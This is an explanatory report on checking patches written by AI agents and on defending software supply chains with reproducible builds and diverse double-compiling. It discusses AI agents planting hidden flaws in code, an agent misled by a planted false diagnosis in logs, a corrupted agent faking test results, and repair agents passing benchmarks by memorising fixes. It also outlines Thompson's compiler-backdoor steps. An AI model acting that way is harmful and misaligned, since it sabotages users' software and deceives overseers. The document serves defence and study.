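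Human developers have long written security patches that are incomplete or introduce new errors. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes did not fully fix the vulnerability and about 5% introduced new errors. An incomplete fix typically took half a year to correct. The estimates come from a close examination of only 50 vulnerabilities, but they are probably too low because the search found only follow-up patches that explicitly mentioned the original. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) examined 1,646 vulnerability fixes that each consisted of several patches.

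Reusing evidence also makes repair agents look better than they are. According to *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an earlier benchmark, which tested each patch with the same exploit it had given the agent. A patch that passes such a test may suppress the crash without fixing the bug, and the agent may have memorised the published fix.

### What has to be independent

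A check can depend on the patch's author in four ways.

| Part of the check | How it can depend on the author | What the shop can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The check accepts the log entry or bug report that prompted the patch | A fault that the shop has reproduced for itself |
| Tests | The agent wrote the tests, or could read them while writing the patch | Tests that the agent cannot see or edit |
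| Environment | The tests run on a machine or copy of the code that the agent has changed | A fresh copy of the last approved version, with only the patch added |
| Reviewer | The same model reviews the patch, or the reviewer relies on the agent's summary | A person or a different model that starts from the code and the original fault |

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a careful test that lacked independent evidence. An AI system wrote patches for 23 security flaws. For each flaw, an exploit had to work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch was removed. All 23 patches passed. But the results came from output that the AI system had copied down itself, and the researchers did not rerun the exploits. A corrupted agent could have reported the same results without running anything.

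### Reproducing the fault on a clean copy

Recall the false explanation in the shop's logs, which blamed the current web server software for a series of failures and recommended an older, vulnerable version. Before the agent changes anything, the pipeline can test this diagnosis on a clean copy of the shop, cut off from the internet and filled with invented customer data:

1. It sends ordinary orders to the copy. They succeed, so the current version can handle normal traffic.
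2. It sends the requests that failed in the real shop. They fail again, as the logs suggest they should.
3. It installs the older version in the copy and sends the same requests once more. They still fail, because the attacker had written them to be invalid.

The version makes no difference, so the diagnosis is wrong and the shop has no reason to install the older version. If the shop had stopped after step 2, the false explanation would have seemed more convincing, because the failures were real. To test a diagnosis, the shop has to change the supposed cause and see whether the fault goes away.

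Some real faults will not appear on a clean copy because they depend on heavy traffic, unusual timing or a particular customer's data. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (Durieux, Hamadi and Monperrus, 2016) cites several studies that found it extremely difficult to reproduce failures from live systems. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but it is still a good reason to have an engineer check the diagnosis before an agent acts on it.

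The pipeline also needs to distinguish a fault that has gone away from a test that never ran. Iranmanesh and colleagues record three outcomes for each exploit: it works, the program blocks it, or the run is inconclusive. A timeout, a failed build or a missing test file counts as inconclusive. With only two outcomes, a patch that stopped the program from starting would look like a successful repair.

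Reproducing the bug does not expose reports like SWEADV's, because their bugs are real, but it can help isolate the harmful request. Once the shop has reproduced the bug, it can remove each part of the patch in turn and check whether the bug returns. If the bug stays fixed without a part, that part needs its own justification. This test would also flag harmless additions, such as clearer error messages, so it is better for directing a reviewer's attention than for blocking patches.

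### Checking what the patch should leave alone

The original program is a source of independent evidence. *DeepDiff* (2026) proposes that a security patch should leave the program's behaviour unchanged on every input that the original handles without crashing. In one of its examples, an incorrect patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the known exploit, but comparing its behaviour with the original's on harmless inputs revealed the mistake.

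Durieux and colleagues' tool, Itzal, takes its inputs from live users. It copies each request to an isolated version of the application that contains the patch. If the original handled a request correctly and the patched version responds differently, Itzal discards the patch. It ignores details that would change anyway, such as dates. The researchers tried Itzal on 34 failures from 14 applications, and on 16 failures they had inserted into three online shops.

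Live requests cover more situations than most test suites, and the author of a patch does not choose them. But like recorded requests, they will not reveal a secret trigger in advance. Itzal's isolated copy can only read the live database, so it cannot properly test code that changes stored data, such as the shop's code for marking an order as paid.

### P2Patch: attacking the repaired program

P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, treats each finished patch as a new target. It uses one AI agent to attack the program and another to repair it, while a separate control program runs every test:

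1. The attacking agent receives a description of a known vulnerability and the suspected code, and writes an exploit. The control program runs it on the original code. If no exploit works within three attempts, P2Patch stops without writing a patch.
2. The repair agent edits the code until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program.
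4. If the control program confirms that the new exploit works, the repair agent has to block it too. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat up to four times.
5. The control program reruns all the exploits and the project's tests. A failed test counts against the patch only if the original code passes it.
6. Two people review the patch without knowing which model or version of the process produced it.

The control program undoes any edit the attacking agent makes to the product's code and any edit the repair agent makes to the exploits, so neither agent can win by cheating in these obvious ways.

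The exploits in these steps helped to shape the patch, so they cannot also measure how good it is. The researchers therefore wrote 390 other exploits by hand and hid them from both agents. Of these, 324 worked on the vulnerable program but not on the officially repaired one. The other 66 worked on both, so the official fix had left a gap. Developers later closed 14 of those gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

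The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. For each vulnerability, they calculated the share of hidden exploits that the patch blocked, leaving out inconclusive runs. A vulnerability without an accepted patch scored zero. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Hidden exploits that the official fix blocks | Hidden exploits that the official fix misses |
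|---|---|---|
| Repair from the description alone | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair with one working exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full P2Patch, with repeated attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent defeated a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. A process that stopped after step 2 would have accepted all 41 patches. Some of the new exploits may have been minor variations, since the control program checked that they worked but not how much they differed from the original.

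Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks. One working exploit made a small difference that could be due to chance. In one case, it led the repair agent to fix a single route when the description alone had led to a broader repair. For 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, full P2Patch and repair from the description did equally well against the exploits that the official fix blocks. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability.

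The hidden exploits also exposed weaknesses in patches from other systems. LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, tested each patch against the single input that had caused a crash, and reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Of the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could score, only 10 had patches that blocked every hidden exploit of the kind that the official fix stops.

These results are strong evidence against reusing one exploit, but weaker evidence about malicious patches. Every exploit in the tests targeted the vulnerability that prompted the repair, so a trojan patch could fix that vulnerability completely, add a backdoor elsewhere, and still block every exploit. Only the project's tests and the two human reviewers would have a chance of stopping it. The same model also wrote the exploits and the patches in each run, so it may have overlooked the same attack routes in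 both.

### CyberDual: AI reviewers against hidden flaws

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers against deliberate attacks. AI agents planted exploitable flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Each attack came with an exploit that the reviewers never saw, and was valid only if that exploit crashed the altered program but not the version without the attack. Six attacking models produced 1,088 valid attacks.

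Three AI reviewers then examined the same attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6-Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. Each reviewer could run code and had to repair any defect it found. A separate program then reran the hidden exploit on the reviewer's final code, so a reviewer got no credit for a warning without a working repair. Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%.

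The table shows the share of attacks that still worked after review.

| What the reviewer examined | Valid attacks | After Sonnet 5 | After Opus 4.8 | After GPT-6-Sol | Number that beat all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commit; attacker had only a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| One commit; attacker also had the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| A series of 50 to 199 commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
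| All attacks | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 |

When the Claude reviewers missed an attack, they usually approved it. In 79 of its 100 misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. The shop could avoid those failures by discarding a rejected patch instead of merging the reviewer's repair. Under that rule, GPT-6-Sol would have let through at most 21 of the 1,088 attacks, or about 2%. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, so it is unknown how many of those the rule would discard.

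The length of a commit series itself made attacks harder to catch. In a separate test, Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the attacks twice, with identical final code each time. It caught 80% when it saw the full series and 90% when it saw only the commits that the attacker had edited and those that depended on them. This agrees with PRWeaver's finding that harmless changes distract a reviewer. A defender cannot reproduce the shorter view exactly, because that requires knowing which commits the attacker edited.

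The catch rates apply only to memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. The instructions also told reviewers to look for exploitable memory errors, which everyday instructions might not do. The rates may therefore overstate how well the same reviewers would detect the shop's trojan discount code, which causes no memory error. The ranking changed in a smaller test on the code that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox, where Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 attacks and GPT-6-Sol caught 85, so a reviewer's record on one kind of software is an unreliable guide to its record on another.

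### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose the shop blocks a patch if either of two reviewers catches the attack. An attack then succeeds only if both miss it. If m<sub>1</sub> is the share of attacks that the first reviewer misses, and c is the share of those misses that the second one catches, the share that gets past both is:

m<sub>1</sub> × (1 − c)

If the two reviewers failed independently, the second would do as well on attacks the first missed as on any others. Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of attacks and GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2%, so both would then miss about 1.3% of attacks (0.143 × 0.092).

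In the tests, however, GPT-6-Sol caught only 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, compared with 91% of all attacks. That is still enough to make a second reviewer worth having, but about 4.4% of attacks get past both, over three times as many as would get past independent reviewers.

The error grows with each reviewer that a defender treats as independent. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that fewer than two of the 1,088 attacks would get past all three reviewers, but 28 did. About 48 attacks got past both Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol, and Opus 4.8 caught only about 20 of those.

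Some of this overlap occurs because certain attacks are harder for every reviewer. If Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol failed independently within each of the three groups in the table, about 2.1% of all attacks would get past both, which is more than 1.3% but less than half of 4.4%. The rest of the overlap must come from similarities within the groups.

A second reviewer can also add false alarms. If each reviewer flags 2% of harmless patches, the pair flags between 2% and 4%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. With 400 harmless patches a month, that means 8 to 16 false alarms.

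The shop should also combine the reviewers' findings, not only their final votes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports a test in which a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 incorrect patches, although its comments on 16 of them named the defect. The model may have treated the affected behaviour as outside the bug report's requirements. A rule that sends any patch with a specific, unresolved concern to an engineer would have caught those 16.

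### Why reviewers miss the same attacks

Models learn from similar data, so they tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The overlap was also greater among more accurate models, so the two best reviewers may be less independent than you would expect from their scores.

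Models from different developers do not necessarily make independent errors either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. However, forecasting is very different from code review, and GPT-4o is an old model. The CyberDual results imply a correlation of only about 0.3 between the misses of Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

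Reviewers can also miss the same error because they have the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. If the agent misunderstood the refund rule but wrote clear, consistent code, two reviewers who see only that code may both approve it. Giving one of them the approved rule would help more than adding a third reviewer who reads the same files.

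How a reviewer examines a patch also seems to matter. In CyberDual's long series, Sonnet 5 opened none of the attacker's lines in 38% of the attacks it missed, and GPT-6-Sol opened none in 36% of those it missed. In every catch with a usable record, the reviewer had read at least one such line. Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the attacks in the second group of the table when it only read the code, and 94% when it also built or ran something.

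Reviewers who wrote their own test inputs also did better. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 60% of the reviews that missed the attack, compared with 27% of those that caught it. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 52% and 15%. Reviews that missed the attack were more likely to have run the project's existing tests, perhaps because a passing result reassured the reviewer. These associations may not be causal, since a reviewer who already suspects a piece of code is more likely to write a test for it.

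The shop could use these differences to divide the work. One model could read every changed line and compare the patch with the original fault, while a model from another developer writes new tests from the approved rules before it sees the patch. Their mistakes should overlap less than those of two models with identical instructions. Yang and colleagues recommend using a reviewer from a second developer, reading every changed line and using new test inputs, but they did not test these measures as defences.

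### When a person should review the patch

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing code. It claims that AI agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply, that human review offers no real assurance, and that the review queue will grow as agents write more code. The point about the queue is sound, and the study of software firms described earlier found longer waits after the firms adopted coding agents.

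People also miss a lot in ordinary code review. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often overlooked a common, easily detected vulnerability. Many more found it after the researchers told them the change contained one. This suggests the reviewers knew enough to find it but were not looking for security problems.

In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) gave 150 participants code to review and asked some of them to focus on security. The instruction made those participants eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code. But a reviewer who gets the same instruction on every patch may stop paying attention to it, which is another reason to use human review selectively.

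Recent evidence also suggests that AI reviewers do not find everything human reviewers find, which weakens the case for replacing people. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewers it tested caught about a third of known defects, and recommends that they assist people instead of deciding what to merge. The defects were ordinary, and two of the three systems tested could not run code, so this result does not contradict CyberDual's much higher rates.

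*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In 109 of 139 cases where people and AI systems had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. The researchers also gave three AI reviewers the changes that had prompted 1,912 concerns from people, and the three together raised only 6.9% of those concerns. AI reviewers concentrated more on formatting and consistency, while people more often noticed that something was missing or that a rule should not exist. The test measured how many of the human reviewers' concerns the AI could reproduce, not how many valid concerns people had missed. The result is still relevant to the shop because a harmful permission can be correctly formatted and consistent with everything around it.

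P2Patch gives more direct evidence that human review can add something after automated checks. When it ran with GPT-5.6-luna, human reviewers rejected 26 of the 92 patches that passed all the automated tests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they rejected only one of 99. Human review was therefore much more useful for the first model, though the paper reports no independent check of whether the rejections were correct. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities waiting for repair. Researchers still depend on it. In *SoK*, Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) found manual checks of patches in 56 of 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair.

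If the shop's agent writes 400 patches a month and a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take 200 hours and reviewing one in ten would take 20. The shop could always review patches that affect payments, permissions, logins or the build pipeline. It could also review patches for faults that the clean copy did not reproduce, and patches on which the AI reviewers disagreed. An attack that every AI reviewer missed would cause no disagreement, so engineers should also read a few patches chosen at random.

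Long reviews of small changes seem to work best. Paul and colleagues (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) reports that reviewers in their study were more likely to catch a defect when the review lasted longer, and less likely when the change covered more directories. The shop should therefore make its agent submit unrelated changes separately, and not count a quick approval as a full review.

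The engineer should start with the reproduced fault, the changed code and the rule the code must follow. The agent's explanation and the AI reviewers' verdicts can come afterwards. An engineer who reads three confident approvals first may look less carefully, and would then probably miss the same attacks as the models.

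## Rebuilding software from reviewed source

Engineers and AI reviewers read source code, but the shop's servers run the package that the build job makes from it. Someone can tamper with that package without changing any reviewed line. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, describes the same gap in free software, where the source is public but most people install ready-made programs, and nobody really knows whether those programs match the source.

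An attacker can tamper with software while a project packages its source, as Jia Tan did by adding a script to the XZ Utils release archives. An attacker can also tamper with it during the build. Attackers hijacked the automated GitHub build of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner. An attacker can also replace the finished file on a download site, as happened with vsFTPd.

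A defender can look for such tampering by building the package again from the reviewed source and comparing the result with the published one.

### How reproducible builds work

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce an identical copy, down to the last bit. This takes four steps:

1. The project fixes the inputs. It records the exact version of the source, the compiler and every library, along with the build instructions. Debian keeps a "buildinfo" file for this purpose with each package.
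2. Developers remove accidental variation. Many builds write the current time or the name of the working folder into the package, or store files in an unpredictable order.
3. Several parties build the package separately, on machines with different administrators.
4. Each party calculates a cryptographic digest of its result and compares it with the digest of the published package.

If all the digests match, an attacker who controls the original build machine either changed nothing or made the same change on every other machine. *Kettle* (2026) points out that users then no longer have to trust the original machine or its operator. But it notes that many commercial builds vary from one run to the next, and that one component whose build varies is enough to break the guarantee.

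### How much of Debian can be rebuilt

Levsen helps run a service that rebuilds Debian's packages and compares them with the published ones. In May 2026, he reported these results for standard 64-bit PCs:

| Part of Debian | Packages reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next release | 97.2% | 512 |
| Trixie, the current release | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for Trixie | 82.7% | 15 |

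For other types of processor, the share of Forky packages ranged from 91.1% to 97.7%. Security updates had the lowest rate in the table, which is unfortunate because administrators install these urgent repairs quickly. There are few of them, though, so a handful of packages can change the rate a lot.

That same month, Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Its software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and holds back updates to packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are. Developers can request exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. These are the safest for an attacker to tamper with, because people already expect their rebuilds not to match.

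The value of a match also depends on how independent the people reporting it are. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding servers for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and urges others to set up their own so that users don't have to rely on him. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that users gain nothing until such verifiers exist and package managers act on their results, by warning users or blocking the package. It also matters whether the check happens before or after publication. F-Droid, an app store for Android phones, verifies apps during the build if their developers have marked them as reproducible, and a separate server tests every app after publication (*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026)). People may therefore install a tampered version of an unmarked app before anyone finds the mismatch.

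### OSS Rebuild and harmless differences

Google's OSS Rebuild extends this work to packages whose developers have not tried to make them reproducible. It covers Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, as Suozzo (2025) explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*. The system works out how to build a package, rebuilds it, removes harmless differences between the rebuilt and published copies, such as how they were compressed, and compares the two. If they match, it publishes a signed record of the build. It does not publish a record for a package that contains code missing from the public source repository.

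Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested OSS Rebuild and a similar tool, Oracle's Macaron, on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages. (White works at Oracle.)

| Result | OSS Rebuild | Macaron |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that the tool could rebuild | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| Rebuilt packages identical to the published ones | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Rebuilt packages whose Python source matched | 93.8% | 83.9% |
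| Packages with matching source that were equivalent overall | 78.9% | 60.2% |

Each row after the first gives a share of the packages that the tool rebuilt, except the last, which covers only those with matching source. The large gap between "identical" and "equivalent" comes mostly from trivial details. For example, a Python package records the name and version of the tool that built it. It also lists digests of its own files, so a difference in one file also changes the list.

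To measure equivalence, the researchers wrote a tool that converts each package to a standard form. Two packages are equivalent if their standard forms are identical. OSS Rebuild does something similar before it compares packages, so it would accept more than the 19.1%.

An attacker might try to hide something in any difference that the conversion discards. The researchers' tool therefore ignores the build tool's name only if that build tool is on a trusted list. It still compares the program code, after removing comments and standardising the layout.

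These figures measure coverage, because the sample consisted of popular packages, not known attacks. They also leave out 1,731 releases with compiled parts, which neither tool rebuilds. A rebuild would help most with those releases, because compiled code is much harder to read than the source in a pure Python package, which an engineer could compare with the repository directly.

### Thompson's compiler attack

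Rebuilders who all use the same corrupted compiler will get matching packages, each with the same backdoor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture behind the title of Roesner and Kohno's paper, described how someone could corrupt a compiler without leaving any trace in source code:

1. The attacker edits the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it makes that program accept a secret password as well as the real one.
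2. The attacker adds a second edit. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both edits into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both edits from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts both edits back. The new compiler can be identical to the old one, so a check that rebuilds the compiler with itself and compares the two would pass.

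Thompson planted such a bug himself, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox obtained the original code and confirmed that it works. In a related attack in 2009, a worm called Induc infected the Delphi compiler and used it to add malicious code to the programs developers compiled.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a test for this attack that uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the suspect one. The test builds on an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998.

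Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code and *T* the second compiler. Write compile(*S*, *T*) for the program that results when *T* compiles *S*. In the simplest case, *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling *S* with an earlier copy of itself:

1. Compile *S* with *A* and check that the result is identical to *A*. If it isn't, some input is still uncontrolled, and the rest of the test will fail too. A corrupted compiler can pass this step.
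2. Compile the same source with the unrelated compiler: *B* = compile(*S*, *T*).
3. Compile the source again with the result: *C* = compile(*S*, *B*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*A* and *B* will contain different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both carry out the instructions in *S*, so they must give the same output when they compile the same source. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will translate it differently, but both versions will print 4. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden edits, *C* will not match *A*, because *A* was not used to produce *C*.

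Wheeler formally proved that a match means *A* corresponds to *S*, provided that *T* translates *S* correctly and *S* describes a compiler that translates its own source correctly. The compiler *T*, the machines and the comparison tool must also contain no hidden code that affects the test. *T* can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't change the result.

A mismatch proves much less than a match, because an honest compiler is certain to pass only if further conditions hold, including that it always gives the same output for the same input. When the test fails, one of the assumptions is false, but engineers may need a long time to find out which.

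AI reviewers from different developers miss many of the same attacks, as the previous section described, and a similar objection applies to compilers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in the 1980s that programs written independently to one specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that his test looks for deliberate sabotage, and that two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying code by accident. This seems right, though an attacker who corrupted both compilers could still defeat the test. Repeating the test with a third compiler would force the attacker to corrupt that one as well.

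### What Wheeler's demonstrations found

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the much larger GNU compiler (GCC) as *T*. The results did not match. After a long search, he traced the difference to two non-malicious causes: a known bug in how the Tiny C Compiler handled certain numbers, and two bytes that it never set to a fixed value. Once he worked around both, the results were identical.

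He then used two small Lisp compilers that another researcher had written, one clean and one sabotaged. Each could compile the clean source into a copy of itself. Diverse double-compiling produced an exact match for the clean compiler and a mismatch for the sabotaged one. The differences included code that checked for a login program, which a compiler has no good reason to do.

To show that the method works on a large compiler, Wheeler tested version 3.0.4 of GCC's C compiler, using Intel's compiler as *T*. The first attempts failed because GCC's build scripts reused an old library file that they were supposed to recompile. After he changed the scripts, the results matched.

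He had to build the suspect copy of GCC himself, however, because Fedora had not kept enough information to recreate the compiler it distributed. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a large compiler, but not that the copies people were using in 2009 were clean. He also left out the operating system and GCC's assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program. An attacker could hide the same trick in any of them, so a full test would have to treat them as part of the compiler. The tests also included only one sabotaged compiler, which is too few to calculate a detection rate.

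An attacker can also exploit gaps between tests through what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, adding the self-copying code to the source of one compiler version and deleting it from the next. Engineers who review only the versions before and after the altered one will find clean source, but the later compiler may still be corrupt. Wheeler recommends testing every release before anyone uses it to compile other software.

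### What a signed build record proves

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a package came from. For a Python package, it can include the repository's address, the commit and the automated workflow that built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework for such records, also grades how well a build process resists tampering.

Before the shop installs a package, it can check the record's signature, confirm that the record belongs to that exact file, and check that it lists the expected repository and workflow. These checks would expose a file that someone had swapped on a download site. They need no second build, so they also work for software that nobody can reproduce. But the shop has to trust the build platform that signed the record. If an attacker hijacks the workflow, as in the Ultralytics attack, the platform could issue a valid record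 for a malicious package.

A release record can point to the wrong source code even when no one has falsified it. Dietrich and White found an example in freezegun, a Python testing tool. The record for version 1.5.2 named the commit that started the release process, which then made another commit to update the version number. Macaron used the recorded commit and built version 1.5.1 instead. Its developers have since fixed the problem. An attacker could use the same gap to add code after the recorded commit, and only someone who rebuilt the package or compared its contents with the source would notice.

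OSS Rebuild's records are stronger evidence in this respect, because they come from a party that has rebuilt the package and compared the result.

A build provenance record does not show what the code's author intended. If the shop's agent merges the trojan discount code, an accurate record will still name the correct repository, commit and build job. Once someone finds the backdoor, engineers can use the record to identify every package built from that commit.

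### Would rebuilding have exposed XZ Utils?

Whether rebuilding software exposes a backdoor depends on what the rebuilder starts from. Linux distributors built XZ from archives that the attacker, Jia Tan, uploaded by hand. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that Jia Tan had set the repository to ignore the script that activated the backdoor, so the script appeared only in those archives. Independent parties who rebuilt the package from the archive would all have got the same backdoor. The archives also came with signature files, but these gave no protection because the attacker published the releases.

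Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra script. But release archives often contain files missing from the repository, which developers generate from the source to make the software easier to build. In *Reconsider reusing upstream tarballs*, a discussion among users of the Linux distribution NixOS, one contributor complains that nobody can reliably reproduce these files. The malicious script was a build file, so it would have been listed among similar, harmless differences, and an engineer would have had to read or regenerate it to tell it apart.

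A defender can avoid much of this work by comparing the finished programs. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building XZ once from the release archive and once from source obtained independently. The two programs should be identical if the archive's extra files are harmless, but would differ if the backdoor were active.

However, the script acted only on builds for two package formats, so the comparison would have had to use one of those builds. NixOS uses neither format, so both builds there could have been clean, and the comparison would have missed the attack. Debian uses one of them, so the comparison would probably have worked there, provided that XZ otherwise built reproducibly from both sources.

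Other defences restrict or monitor the build itself. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating build stages so that the one compiling the library cannot read test files. This would have kept Jia Tan's false test files out of the XZ library. Suozzo claims that OSS Rebuild can detect unusual activity during builds like XZ's, but the announcement includes no test of this, and the system does not cover software distributed the way XZ was.

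### Backdoors in the reviewed source

Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and could have put the script there too. The archive and the repository would then have matched, as would every rebuild. The comparison is still worthwhile because it forces an attacker to put the harmful code where reviewers can see it, although someone still has to recognise it.

None of the methods in this section can detect malicious code that is already in the source. Levsen notes that insecure software remains insecure even if its build is reproducible, and Wheeler makes the same point about compilers that pass his test. A rebuild would have exposed the false vsFTPd release, whose source was clean, but it would have reproduced the backdoor that an attacker committed to PHP's repository.

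In the shop, a second build job could rebuild each package on a separate machine, and the servers could reject any package whose digests from the two builds differ. The operations agent should have no access to that machine or its account. This would expose changes to the package by someone who had taken over the first build job, but not by an agent that edits the build instructions in the repository, because both jobs would follow them. Engineers therefore have to review those instructions as carefully as the code. If they approve Saturday's patch with the trojan discount code in it, the two jobs will produce identical packages whose checkout accepts the discount code as payment.
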